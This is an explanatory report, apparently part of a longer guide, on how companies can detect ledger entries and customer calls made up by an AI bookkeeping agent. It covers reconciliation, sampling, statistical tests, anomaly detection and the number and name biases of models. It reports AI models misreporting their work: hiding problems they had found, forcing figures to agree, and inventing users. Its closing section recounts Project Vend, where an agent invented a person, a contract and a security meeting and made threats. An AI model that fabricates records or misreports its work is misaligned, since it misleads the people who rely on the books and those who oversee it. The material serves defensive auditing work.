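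Fees and combined deposits also cause innocent mismatches. A card payment of $1,400 may arrive as $1,360 after the card company's fee, or as part of one deposit that covers a whole day's sales.

A bank reconciliation cannot reveal an invented sale with no recorded payment, because there is no bank transaction to check. It can also miss an invented sale if the agent assigns a genuine deposit to the invoice. Suppose the agent invents a $1,400 invoice to one garage, and another garage paid $1,400 that week. If the agent assigns that payment to the invented invoice, every line on the bank statement will match a ledger entry. The error is discovered only when the second garage gets a reminder for a bill it has already paid.

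Comparing only balances is even riskier. An invented receipt of $1,400 and an invented refund of $1,400 cancel out, so the balances match even though both entries are false. The matching program should get the statement directly from the bank. If the agent copies the statement into a spreadsheet first, it can add a payment that the bank never recorded.

### Matching orders, deliveries and invoices

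In three-way matching, a company compares its purchase order, the warehouse's receipt for the goods and the supplier's invoice before paying. An invented invoice should fail this check because nobody ordered or received the goods.

Partial deliveries are a common innocent cause of a mismatch. If the wholesaler orders 100 discs at $22 and 60 arrive, an invoice for all 100 is $880 too high until the other 40 arrive. Price changes, delivery charges and damaged goods cause mismatches too. Companies often accept small differences to avoid stopping every invoice, but an invented charge within that tolerance will pass. Services are also harder to match, since a cleaning contract produces no goods receipt to compare with the invoice.

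For a sale, the wholesaler can match the customer's order, the delivery note and its own invoice. If the agent posted only an invoice, the match fails. But an agent that runs the whole process can also write the order and the delivery note, and the three documents will then agree whether or not the sale took place.

The match becomes useful again if the wholesaler replaces the agent's documents with ones the agent could not have written. It can look for the garage's order in the mail server and for the delivery in the carrier's own records. Neither exists here. The carrier record could be missing for an innocent reason, such as the garage collecting the discs itself, so someone should ask the warehouse before reversing the sale.

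The garage can also catch the invention if the wholesaler sends it the invoice, because it will find no matching purchase order or goods receipt and should refuse to pay. This doesn't help if the agent posted the invoice but never sent it.

### Stock counts

In a stock count, staff compare the quantity recorded in the books with the quantity on the shelf. Suppose the wholesaler had 200 brake discs before the invented sale. The delivery note reduced the recorded quantity to 160, but staff still count 200 on the shelf.

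An invented sale produces a surplus, meaning more stock than the books show, whereas theft and breakage produce a shortage. An invented purchase also produces a shortage, because the books include goods that never arrived. A surplus can have innocent causes too, such as an unrecorded customer return or goods recorded as delivered but not yet shipped.

If someone stole 40 discs in the same period, the theft would offset the invented sale and the count would match the books, so nobody would notice either problem. A count also would not detect the invented sale if the agent posted the invoice without a delivery note, or if the sale was for a service.

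Adjusting the stock figure makes the books agree with the shelf but leaves the invented invoice in place. The wholesaler should therefore find out why there are 40 extra discs before it posts an adjustment, and it should not let the agent post one alone.

### Asking the customer or the bank

An auditor can also write to the garage and ask what it owes, which is called a confirmation request. The US rules for these requests are in *AS 2310*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees audits of public companies. The wholesaler may be too small for these rules to apply, but its accountant can use the same procedure.

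Suppose the ledger shows that the garage owes $3,200, including the invented $1,400, but the garage replies that it owes $1,800. The difference might be innocent, for example if the garage has just sent a payment or returned some goods, so the auditor has to check what caused it.

The wording of the request affects how reliable the answer is. If the letter states the $3,200, a clerk at the garage might sign it without checking. With a blank form, the garage has to fill in the amount itself. According to the PCAOB, this may give more reliable evidence, but fewer customers may reply because it takes more effort. A negative confirmation asks the garage to reply only if it disagrees. This gives much weaker evidence, because a customer who never opened the letter looks the same as one who agrees. The standard does not accept negative confirmations as sufficient evidence on their own.

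The auditor must choose the items, send the requests and receive the answers directly. This is especially useful when an agent handles the wholesaler's email, since the agent could otherwise answer in the garage's place or summarise its reply. The standard lists signs that someone may have intercepted a reply, such as an unexpected sender address or a response that doesn't identify the person confirming. If the garage replies to the wholesaler by mistake, the auditor should ask it to send the answer again, directly to the auditor. A spoken answer alone doesn't count as a response.

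US auditors should check cash and money owed by customers either by asking the outside party for confirmation or by looking directly at records that party maintains, for instance on the bank's secure website. If experience shows that customers don't reply, auditors can use other external evidence of the debt, such as later payments or a carrier's shipping documents, but they would find neither for the invented sale.

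A confirmation of the balance fails if the agent also invented the garage's payment. The ledger then says the garage owes $1,800, and the garage agrees. Asking about the individual invoice would still expose the sale, as would the bank statement:

| Check | Invoice only | Invoice and delivery note | Invoice, delivery note and payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank reconciliation | No difference | No difference | $1,400 missing from the statement |
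| Matching with the carrier's records | No delivery | No delivery | No delivery |
| Stock count | No difference | 40 discs too many | 40 discs too many |
| Confirmation of the balance | $1,400 too high | $1,400 too high | No difference |

### When agents do the reconciling

Some companies may want an agent to do this matching too. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) tests a system with a catalogue of 200 business agents, 69 of them for finance. One clears open items in the ledger according to matching rules, and another matches invoices between companies in the same group. An agent that both posts and reconciles entries could explain away entries it invented, so it matters how agents behave when two records disagree.

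Penrose, a group of AI researchers in New York, ran an early test on a year of financial data from a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue. It had models close the books month by month and compared the results with a human accountant's. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025) reports that after the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's. Later the errors built up until overall balances were more than 15% off, or about half a million dollars.

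The models sometimes recorded transactions before they had correctly interpreted the source data, then struggled to correct them. Once the books contained errors, the models became confused and stopped trying to fix them, which led to more errors. The models are now more than a year old, so the percentages are out of date, but the way the errors accumulated is still a good reason to reconcile every month, before the agent bases new entries on a wrong balance.

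In *FinBalance*, Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on sets of invoices, bank statements and contracts from made-up businesses. In 480 cases, the model had to write the ledger entries, cite the documents behind each one and produce a balance sheet. In another 230, the documents contradicted each other, and the model had to identify the contradiction instead of producing a balance sheet.

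The best model got 46% of the balance sheets exactly right. Several models' entries were much more accurate than their balance sheets. DeepSeek Chat's balance sheet was right in 7% of cases, but when the researchers' software added up the model's entries, the result was right in 47%. Companies should therefore let ordinary accounting software calculate the totals.

Citations were a bigger problem for anyone checking the records, because they often led from a correct entry to a document that didn't support it. In a smaller set of cases, Gemini 3 Flash cited the wrong documents for 52% of the entries with the correct accounts and amounts. Stronger instructions about citations lowered that share by only 1.4 percentage points, while removing the irrelevant documents lowered it by 26.4.

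The researchers also tested software that told each model how its balance sheet differed from its own entries and gave it one chance to revise. Across three models, the share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 points, but the models became worse at identifying contradictory documents. Claude Haiku 4.5's score on contradictions fell by 52 points and Qwen 3's by 17. Gemini 3 Flash's fell by 13, which could be due to chance.

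Tumpati and colleagues think the feedback pushed models towards making the figures agree when they should have reported a conflict. A company could cause the same problem by telling its agent that the bank account is $1,400 out and asking it to fix the difference. It would be safer to ask the agent to list the unmatched lines and let a person decide what to post. The test used clean text from synthetic documents, so models might do worse with real paperwork.

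*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that is closer to an accountant's ordinary work. Its 160 tasks come from the month-end close of ten fictional companies, and accountants wrote the tasks and the marking criteria. Claude Fable 5 did best of the nine models, meeting 56.4% of the criteria. No model got more than 2.6% of the tasks completely right in all eight attempts, and on 58% of the tasks every model failed every attempt. The researchers chose tasks that earlier models did poorly on, so agents probably do better on routine bookkeeping.

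One practice task shows how two matching records can mislead an agent. A law firm had spent $23,500 on outside lawyers for a client's case and mistakenly entered it as an ordinary expense instead of an advance to the client. Muse Spark 1.1, a model from Meta, compared the list of client advances with the ledger account for advances, found $0 in both, and concluded that the ledger needed no correction. The two records matched because the $23,500 was missing from both. A reconciliation between two internal records can hide an invented entry in the same way, although nothing was invented in this case.

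Agents can also find a discrepancy and then ignore it. According to *Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Accounting* (Kern, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), a model might correctly identify a problem early in a task, then omit or contradict it in its final entry. A reviewer who sees only that entry would not know the agent had found the problem.

Newer models score much higher. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists Gemini 4 Argon at 71.5%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 70.7% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 70.4%, with margins of error of almost 5 points. These scores are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones because the test now has 100 tasks. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* still concludes that the best agents cannot reliably close the books, since they fully complete only a small share of tasks on the first try.

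Models do better on narrower work. Digits, which sells accounting software, had models and outsourced accountants sort 2,000 transactions into the right accounts, and five of the models beat the accountants. Digits had an interest in the result because it was also testing its own product, which came first. Sorting a transaction correctly also doesn't show that it happened, since an agent could put the invented $1,400 in the right account.

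### How many entries to check by hand

A program can match every ledger entry that involves the bank, but a person has to phone a carrier or read a contract, so the wholesaler will check only some entries by hand. Suppose again that 20 of its 10,000 monthly entries are invented, and a clerk checks a random sample of 100.

Each invented entry has a 99% chance of staying out of the sample. The chance that all 20 stay out is roughly 0.99 multiplied by itself 20 times, or 82%. The sample therefore contains at least one invented entry only about 18% of the time. In general:

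chance of finding at least one ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)^k

Here N is the number of entries, n is the size of the sample and k is the number of invented entries.

| Random sample | Chance of at least one invented entry | Invented entries in the sample, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18% | 0.2 |
| 500 | 64% | 1 |
| 1,390 | 95% | 2.8 |

Checking 1,390 entries at five minutes each takes about 116 hours and gives the clerk a 95% chance of finding at least one invented entry. On average, 17 of the 20 invented entries would remain undetected. To have a 95% chance of finding all 20, the clerk would need to check 9,975 entries.

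If the clerk finds nothing wrong in 100 random entries, the ledger could still plausibly contain nearly 300 invented ones. All these figures assume that the clerk recognises every invented entry in the sample. If the clerk recognises only half of them, the chance of finding one in a sample of 100 falls from 18% to about 10%.

The wholesaler can improve its chances of finding invented entries by sampling those more likely to be false, such as sales without a carrier record, payments missing from the bank statement or entries that followed a faulty lookup. An anomaly score, which measures how unusual an entry is, can also help select them. Suppose 1,000 entries meet such criteria and include 16 of the 20 invented entries. A random sample of 100 from this group has about an 82% chance of containing at least one invented entry, and a sample of 170 is enough for a 95% chance.

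Checking the whole group would take about 83 hours and could uncover all 16 invented entries in it, but would miss the other four. The benefit of checking the group depends on how well the criteria pick out invented entries. If the group contained only two, the same share as the rest of the ledger, a sample of 100 from it would do about as well as one from the whole ledger. If it contained none, the clerk would find none there.

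Targeted checks also can't show how common invented entries are. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the US standard on audit evidence, does not allow auditors to project results from specially selected items to the rest. If eight of the 100 suspicious entries are false, it doesn't follow that 8% of the ledger is false. The wholesaler could therefore spend most of its time on suspicious entries and also check a small random sample, which might reveal a kind of invention that its criteria miss.

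The standard also lets auditors test every item, for example when software can apply a procedure effectively to all of them. Bank matching often fits that description, so it makes sense to run it on the full ledger first and use the clerk's time for unmatched entries and sales that have no payment yet.

### What the standards say about electronic evidence

*AS 1105* ranks evidence by its source and how the auditor gets it. Evidence from a knowledgeable, independent outsider is generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company. Evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence passed on by someone else, and original documents are more reliable than converted copies. For the garage's supposed payment, an auditor should trust the bank's website more than a statement file from the wholesaler, and trust both more than the agent's summary.

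Having more evidence does not make up for its poor quality, so ten documents written by the same agent would not prove the sale. The standard also says that questioning a company's staff is not enough by itself to support a conclusion about the accounts. It does not mention AI agents here, but the same caution should apply to an agent's answers.

A newer paragraph, 10A, covers information that a company receives electronically from outside and passes on to the auditor, such as a bank statement or customer order. This happens often, and agents make it more common. The auditor must find out where the information came from and how the company received, stored and processed it. The auditor must also test whether the company changed it, or test the controls that should prevent improper changes. If the wholesaler's agent converts bank statements into spreadsheets, the auditor would need to examine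 that conversion. The paragraph applies to financial years that begin on or after December 15, 2025 (PCAOB, 2025), so for many companies it first affects the 2026 audit.

Outside the US, many countries use the International Standards on Auditing. ISA 505, the current standard on confirmations, also requires auditors to keep control of the requests they send. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, which writes these standards, is revising its rules on evidence. In August, the IAASB (2026) proposed stricter requirements for judging whether information is relevant and reliable, along with a definition of audit evidence that reflects digital records. It chose general principles over rules for particular technologies, so the new standards are unlikely to treat an agent's entries as a separate category.

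The proposals are open for comment until December 15, 2026. A draft revision of ISA 505 is due for public consultation in February 2027 if the board approves it, according to the IAASB's *Latest On Our Projects* (2026). In its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026), the board aims to finalize the evidence standards in late 2027 and ISA 505 in early 2028.

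## Statistical detection of unusual entries

A company can reconcile an entry only if somebody else kept a record of the same event. It can search the remaining entries for any that look out of place, and it can also use this kind of search to decide which entries a clerk should check first. Many unusual entries are genuine, though, and an invented entry may look ordinary.

### Simple rules

Auditors already use rules called journal entry tests to pick out ledger entries for closer inspection. The wholesaler could start with five:

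| Rule | What it could catch | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Same customer, amount and date | One sale recorded twice | A garage that places the same order twice in a day |
| Gap or jump in numbering | A made-up purchase order number | A cancelled document |
| Impossible time | A delivery dated before its order | A mistyped date |
| Round amount | A guess in place of an invoiced figure | Rent or a deposit |
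| Customer with no other trace | An invented customer | A new customer |

Accounting software usually numbers a wholesaler's own invoices in sequence, so an invented invoice leaves no gap. Numbers that should come from outside the company, such as a customer's purchase order numbers, are more useful for detection. If a garage's last three purchase orders were numbered 1041, 1047 and 1052, someone should check an order numbered 2210.

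Duplicates are common in genuine ledgers. In *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026) examined four real companies' ledgers and found that between 3.9% and 19.8% of postings repeated all ten recorded details of an earlier one. The exports contained no exact times or descriptions, which might have distinguished some of these postings. A rule that flags duplicates therefore works better if it also compares order numbers.

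Some rules for flagging unusual entries were written for people and make little sense for agents. For example, a posting at 3 a.m. on a Sunday is odd in an office with human bookkeepers, but an agent may work at any hour.

Invented customers are easier to detect in bulk. *Czech political candidate and donation datasets* tests for made-up political donors by checking whether donors' birthdays are evenly spread over the days of the month, because people are bad at inventing random digits. No party's donors failed the test at the usual 5% level, although two parties came close. A similar test might have worked on the 4,000 users that Replit's agent invented, if they had birth dates, but it can't show whether a particular customer exists.

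Rules can produce many false alarms. For *Anomaly Detection in General Ledger Data* (2026), Gronewald, Rombach and colleagues generated 51,076 journal entries for a fictional garden tool company and planted 573 anomalies. Their four rules flagged the 1,000 largest entries, large cash payments, late postings and postings outside working hours. Together the rules flagged 10,592 entries, about a fifth of the ledger. These included all 573 anomalies, but only because the researchers had planted each one where a rule would flag it.

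### Benford's law

In many sets of real amounts, small first digits are much more common than large ones. Benford's law gives the expected share of amounts that start with the digit d:

P(d) = log10(1 + 1/d)

About 30.1% of amounts should start with 1 and only 4.6% with 9. Sales that grow at a steady percentage rate illustrate why. They have to double to get from $100 to $200 but grow by only 11% to get from $900 to $1,000, so they spend much longer in the first range than in the second.

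Amounts tend to follow Benford's law if they range over several powers of ten, have no fixed minimum or maximum, and combine many prices and quantities. Invoice numbers do not follow it, because someone assigns them in order. Sales of one product may not follow it either. If most garages order between 20 and 28 brake discs at $35 each, their invoices run from $700 to $980 and all start with 7, 8 or 9.

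Suppose the wholesaler tests two batches of 100 payments of widely varying sizes. Batch A is genuine. The agent invented all of batch B and used the nine digits about equally often.

| First digit | Expected | Batch A | Batch B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.1 | 22 | 12 |
| 2 | 17.6 | 14 | 9 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 13 | 13 |
| 4 | 9.7 | 14 | 10 |
| 5 | 7.9 | 9 | 14 |
| 6 | 6.7 | 8 | 11 |
| 7 | 5.8 | 9 | 12 |
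| 8 | 5.1 | 6 | 10 |
| 9 | 4.6 | 5 | 9 |

The chi-squared test measures the distance between the observed and expected counts:

chi-squared = sum of (observed − expected)² ÷ expected

For the digit 1 in batch A, this is (22 − 30.1)² ÷ 30.1, or about 2.2. The total for all nine digits is 7.2 for batch A and 38.1 for batch B. When amounts follow the law, the total exceeds 15.5 only 5% of the time, so batch A passes and batch B fails.

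In very large samples, the chi-squared test also rejects data with tiny, harmless deviations, as *Benford's Law as a Distributional Prior for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) points out. An alternative is the mean absolute deviation, the average gap between the observed and expected shares, with a common cutoff of 0.015. In small samples, however, chance alone can push this measure over the cutoff. Batch A scores 0.026 and would fail, but 100 amounts drawn at random from the Benford distribution would score about 0.023 on average.

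Neither measure would find the wholesaler's 20 invented entries among 10,000. Even if all 20 amounts started with 9, the ledger would contain about 477 such amounts instead of the 458 that Benford's law predicts. That count typically varies by about 21 by chance.

Invented amounts may also follow Benford's law. *Benford's Curse* (Shao, Lu and Yang, 2025) found that the digits in a large collection of training text closely matched the law. The researchers also gave six open models arithmetic problems whose answers used every digit equally often, and the models produced too many small digits. When Mistral-7B made a mistake, the first wrong digit was even more likely to be small. The study tested arithmetic rather than invented payments, but the results suggest that when a model guesses an amount, it may produce one that looks natural.

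Genuine amounts can fail a Benford test, as the brake disc invoices would, so the test is most useful for comparing a large batch of entries with earlier batches of the same kind.

### Isolation forests

Rules and digit tests check one or two details at a time. A learned detector uses many fields together to score how unusual each entry is, and it does not need examples of fraud.

An isolation forest scores an entry by how quickly random cuts separate it from the others:

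1. The program draws a random sample of entries, often 256.
2. It picks a field at random, such as the amount, and a random cutting point between the lowest and highest values.
3. It splits the sample at that point and keeps splitting each part in the same way until the entries are alone or it reaches a set limit.
4. It repeats this hundreds of times and averages the number of cuts each entry needed.

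Suppose a sample contains sales between $35 and $1,400 and one sale of $50,000. The first cut on the amount has a 97% chance of falling between $1,400 and $50,000, which would isolate the large sale.

The program converts the average into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 2^(−average cuts ÷ typical cuts)

In a sample of 256 entries, it typically takes about 10.2 cuts to separate one entry from the rest, which gives a score of 0.5. An entry that needs only four cuts scores 0.76. The invented sale of 40 brake discs for $1,400 would probably get an unremarkable score, because many genuine sales resemble it.

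### Autoencoders

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an entry into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the entry from them. Gronewald, Rombach and colleagues represented each journal entry as 92 numbers, which their network compressed to three. Three numbers can't hold every detail, so the network has to learn the regular patterns in the ledger, such as which tax rate goes with which account. As a result, it rebuilds common entries much more accurately than unusual ones.

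The anomaly score is the reconstruction error, usually the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt values. Here is a simplified example with three fields:

| | Amount (scaled) | Standard tax rate | Weekend | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary entry | 0.14 | 1 | 0 | |
| Rebuilt | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Unusual entry | 0.14 | 0 | 1 | |
| Rebuilt | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.483 |

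The network was trained on few untaxed weekend sales of this size, so its reconstruction looks more like a normal sale. The company then has to choose how large the reconstruction error must be before an entry is flagged. The researchers flagged the 1% of entries with the largest errors.

### Results on journal entries

On the garden tool ledger, the methods differed greatly in how many planted anomalies they found and how many normal entries they flagged:

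| Method | Anomalies found, of 573 | Normal entries flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 573 | 10,019 | 5% |
| Isolation forest | 554 | 5,546 | 9% |
| Autoencoder | 138 | 373 | 27% |
| Isolation forest with rule results as extra inputs | 573 | 1,881 | 23% |

The paper reports a precision of 0.55 for the isolation forest, which is the average of its precision for anomalies (9%) and for normal entries (nearly 100%). A company comparing products should ask whether a quoted precision is this kind of average or the precision for anomalies alone.

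Unusual entries are harder to detect in real ledgers. Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev altered 1.5% of the postings in their four client ledgers and counted how many of these appeared among each detector's 100 highest-ranked postings. A random selection of 100 postings would contain 1.5 on average. The isolation forest's top 100 contained 3 to 11, depending on the ledger. A simpler method, which scores a posting by its distance from similar postings, found 29 to 42.

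The autoencoder found 98 anomalies in the largest ledger, but at least 95 were of the same kind, a posting to an account that nobody had used before. An auditor who read that list would have learned almost nothing about the other four kinds, which included extreme amounts and unusual pairs of accounts.

How the researchers prepared the data also affected what the detectors found. They gave every account its own column, so a new account stood out. They did not do this for the contra account (the account on the other side of the posting), and none of the nine detectors found more than 15% of the new contra accounts in its first 100 postings. A wholesaler hoping to catch invented customers would have to prepare its data so that a new customer is visible to the detector.

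The researchers also tested five detectors, including the autoencoder, on a public synthetic ledger. Of each detector's 100 top-ranked entries, 96 to 99 were legitimate entries on rarely used accounts, such as wages and rent. The detectors did badly on payments that settled an unrelated transaction, because each entry looked normal by itself. A simple comparison of each payment with the record it settled ranked all 20 such payments in its top 1,000.

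Feedback from reviewers can help a detector find more anomalies but few new kinds. When a detector learned from a simulated auditor's labels, the number of anomalies found per 100 reviews rose from 40 to 68, but the number of different kinds rose only from 2.7 to 3.0 out of eight. If a clerk marks duplicate invoices as false, for example, the detector may learn to find mostly duplicate invoices.

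Language models can also detect unusual entries. *AuditCopilot* (Kadir, Macharla Vasu et al., 2025) tested several on 5,000 entries from a real, anonymised ledger. An isolation forest found 315 of 329 anomalies and raised 719 false alarms. Gemma-7B, a small open model that also received the isolation forest's verdicts and summary statistics, found 256 anomalies and raised 32 false alarms. With the same prompt, Llama-3.1-8B raised 1,369 false alarms.

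No auditor had confirmed that those 329 entries were wrong. The researchers had no fraud labels, so they used journal entry tests to decide which entries counted as anomalies. The results therefore measure agreement with those tests. In the two Gronewald studies, researchers or software had planted the anomalies. None of the three studies shows how many confirmed frauds or agent-invented entries a detector would find.

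### Checking the order of events

An entry that looks normal by itself may still come at the wrong point in a process. In conformance checking, a program compares a log of events with a model of the permitted process. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) lists three main techniques. The program can test individual rules, such as "no invoice before delivery". In token replay, it moves a marker through the model as each event occurs and notes where the marker cannot advance. In alignment, it finds the closest match between the whole sequence of events and a sequence the model permits.

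*Process Mining Meets Visual Analytics* (2022) describes how alignment works. The program pairs each logged event with a step in the process where it can, and adds a cost for every event or step left over. Suppose the wholesaler's process has five steps, but the log for one sale contains an order, a discount change, an invoice and a payment:

| Permitted process | Logged event | Cost |
|---|---|---|
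| Order | Order | 0 |
| Customer's confirmation | None | 1 |
| Delivery note | None | 1 |
| None | Discount change | 1 |
| Invoice | Invoice | 0 |
| Payment | Payment | 0 |

The total cost is 3. If nothing had matched, it would have been 9, for five missing steps and four extra events. Fitness, a common measure, is 1 minus the actual cost divided by this maximum, here 1 − 3/9, or 0.67.

The missing confirmation and delivery note are good reasons to look at the sale. But if the agent had also posted those two records, the discount would have been the only deviation. Conformance checking is therefore stronger when some events come from systems the agent doesn't control, such as the warehouse's barcode scanner.

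Timing can also help detect fabricated entries. An agent can post an order and its delivery note two seconds apart, but warehouse staff cannot pack 40 brake discs in two seconds. A check of only the sequence of steps would accept this sale. *Conformance checking* (2020), a review of the field, found a need for more techniques that consider other aspects of a process.

### Numbers and names that models prefer

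If agents invent values in a recognisable way, a company could search for that pattern. Researchers have found several such patterns, mostly outside business records.

Language models are poor at choosing random numbers. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 in 78% of cases. When they told it not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52% of cases. Five other model families also favoured particular numbers, but mostly different ones: 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1.

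Training models to follow instructions seems to make their choices less even. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compared models before and after such training and found this effect in all 15 usable pairs. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested 11 models on 15 statistical distributions. When each of 1,000 numbers came from a separate request, ten of the models failed every test. When a model wrote all 1,000 in one answer, the median pass rate was only 7%.

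An agent that makes up one missing order number at a time is closer to the first of these conditions, so it might repeat its inventions, but the pattern depends on the task. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that Kimi-k2.5 chose fairly evenly between −10 and 10 in English but always gave the same number in Chinese. Most models chose almost evenly among four-digit PINs, which are more like order numbers than numbers from 1 to 100 are. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that strong models can produce reasonably random numbers by running code, which many business agents can do.

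Language models also tend to reuse the same names. For *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) had 20 models write 44,782 stories in four languages. In stories written without special instructions, a model's most common name accounted for more than a fifth of its named characters on average. In French, 16.6% of named characters were called Leo, compared with 0.7% of registered births.

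A blacklist of such names would not work for long. When the researchers banned each model's 20 most common names, new favourites appeared, such as Hemlock for one of Google's Gemma models. The favourites also varied by model and language. It is more useful to measure repetition directly, as the researchers did with the probability that two randomly chosen characters share a name:

probability = sum of c × (c − 1) ÷ (N × (N − 1))

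Here c is the number of times each name occurs and N is the total number of characters. If one name appears 22 times among 100 invented contacts and nobody else shares a name, the probability that two contacts picked at random have the same name is 4.7%. The wholesaler could compare this with the figure for customers it knows to be real.

Agents inventing business contacts may behave differently from models writing fiction. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026) reports a more restricted test, in which six models completed a sentence by choosing between two names. The models chose popular and older names more often, and such names would be harder to notice in a customer file than a name like Hemlock.

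### Narrow spread and missing oddities

Invented data often varies too little. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reviews research in which models answered surveys in place of people. In one set of 19 studies it covers, the models' answers varied less than those of the people they imitated. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) found that models also avoided the ends of the answer scale. If the wholesaler's agent made up customer satisfaction scores, they might include too many fours and too few ones and fives.

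Real data also contains rare entries that models leave out. *LLMSynthor* (2025) checked online shop transactions for unlikely combinations, such as a very low price for a large appliance. These made up 0.6% of real transactions and 0.0% of those a language model wrote from examples. *FASTGEN* (2025) reports that when a model instead writes a program to generate the data, the program may also drop rare categories.

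The absence of oddities can't show that a small batch is fabricated. If 0.6% of genuine transactions contain an oddity, a batch of 20 has an 89% chance of containing none. The wholesaler would need about 500 transactions before the absence of oddities became suspicious.

Basic format checks are even less likely to help. *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets* describes a table of 6,166 surgical patients that GPT-4o invented. Every column was complete, the averages and ranges were plausible, and each patient's body mass index matched their height and weight.

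The strongest evidence that fabricated data has a statistical signature comes from a study of scientific papers. *TAB-AUDIT* (Huang, Peng and Qu, 2026) compared tables in 1,012 real papers on language technology with tables in 976 papers fabricated by GPT-4o. The fabricated tables had normal headings and labels, but their numbers were unusual for tables of that kind. They also tended to be too regular, and their values less often formed meaningful differences or percentage changes.

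A classifier that used these features reached an AUROC of 0.987, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Three doctoral students who judged 50 tables by eye reached 0.66. The classifier's AUROC fell to 0.883 on papers by the newer GPT-5.2, which it was not trained on, so the signature carried over to another model but less reliably. A single invented ledger entry also gives a classifier far fewer numbers to work with than a paper full of tables.

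Across these studies, many models tend to repeat values and avoid rare ones, but the specific values they favour differ between models. A company that wants to use these traits has to measure them on its own agent, and again after every model change.

### When one agent writes every entry

A signature of machine-written text helps most when people write the genuine entries and a machine writes the false ones. At the wholesaler, the same agent writes both and uses the same phrases for a real call as for an invented one. A detector of machine-written text would therefore flag all 2,000 customer contacts logged each month, including the 1,990 genuine ones.

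Ordinary anomaly detectors also have less information to use when one agent posts every entry. Many of the planted anomalies in the garden tool ledgers were entries posted by an unusual user, such as an accountant who did not normally handle cash. With a single agent, the user field is always the same, and whether an entry was posted during working hours means little.

The quantity and the contact's name come from the customer in a genuine order but from the model in an invented one. The wholesaler could therefore ignore the wording and compare the values in sales that have no outside match with those in sales the bank has confirmed. If one contact name appears in six of 30 unmatched sales but hardly ever in matched ones, those six are worth checking by phone. Twenty invented entries a month may be too few to form a pattern, and no statistical test could separate invented values from genuine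 ones if both had exactly the same distribution.

### False alarms and a second check

Even a good detector raises many false alarms when invented entries are rare. Suppose the wholesaler's detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%, which is better than most of the results above. It flags 18 of the 20 invented entries and about 200 of the 9,980 genuine ones, so its precision is about 8%. At five minutes an entry, checking all 218 flagged entries takes around 18 hours a month.

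A second check with the same recall and false positive rate changes the result dramatically, provided its errors are independent of the first one's:

| | First check only | Flagged by both | Flagged by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented entries flagged | 18 | about 16 | nearly 20 |
| Genuine entries flagged | about 200 | about 4 | about 395 |
| Precision | 8% | 80% | 5% |

Before any check, there is one invented entry for every 499 genuine ones. An invented entry is 45 times as likely to be flagged as a genuine one (90% ÷ 2%), so one flag raises the odds that an entry is invented to 45 to 499, or about 1 to 11. A second independent flag multiplies the odds by 45 again, to about 4 to 1. However, if the wholesaler requires both flags, it misses about four invented entries instead of two.

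The benefit shrinks quickly if both checks raise the same false alarms. If the second check also flagged half of the first one's 200 false alarms, about 100 would remain and precision would be 14%.

Gronewald, Rombach and colleagues compared rules alone with a combination of rules and an isolation forest. Keeping only the entries that both methods flagged reduced false alarms from 10,019 to 1,214 and raised precision from 5% to 31%, while the number of anomalies found fell from 573 to 554. The two methods' false alarms were almost independent, since the isolation forest flagged 12% of the normal entries that the rules had flagged and 11% of normal entries overall.

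Two statistical detectors may miss the same fabricated entries in a real ledger, because an invented sale that resembles hundreds of genuine ones can pass every test for unusual entries. A better second check uses information from outside the ledger. For example, a wholesaler could run one detector and then look for each flagged sale in the carrier's delivery records. A second detector would also flag a genuine sale on a rarely used account, but the carrier would have a record of the delivery.

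## Verifying that a customer conversation took place

An invented phone call is harder to detect than an invented sale, which eventually conflicts with other evidence, such as the bank statement or the number of discs on the shelf. A call doesn't change the cash or stock, and a language model can describe one that never took place as fluently and specifically as a real one.

### Conversations nobody had

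In Project Vend, a 2025 experiment, Anthropic let an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7 manage a small shop in its San Francisco office. On March 31 the agent referred to a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the experiment. An Andon Labs employee pointed out that no such person existed. The agent threatened to find another restocking service, and later claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' fictional address.

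The next day the agent promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees questioned this, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Its internal notes then recorded a meeting in which security supposedly said that, as an April Fool's joke, someone had modified the agent to believe it was human. The agent gave employees this explanation. Anthropic, the other party, says the meeting never happened.

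In both cases, the people who could contradict the agent were nearby and heard its claims. A garage never sees the wholesaler's customer file, so an invented call with Dana could stay there for years. It could also spread, because a grounding check that accepts an agent's notes as a source would accept the invented meeting too. The shop's agent kept such notes because its full history did not fit in the context window. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) tested a similar effect by adding AI-written notes with unsupported diagnoses to older hospital records. Later AI summaries repeated the diagnoses, and standard quality measures did not detect the problem.

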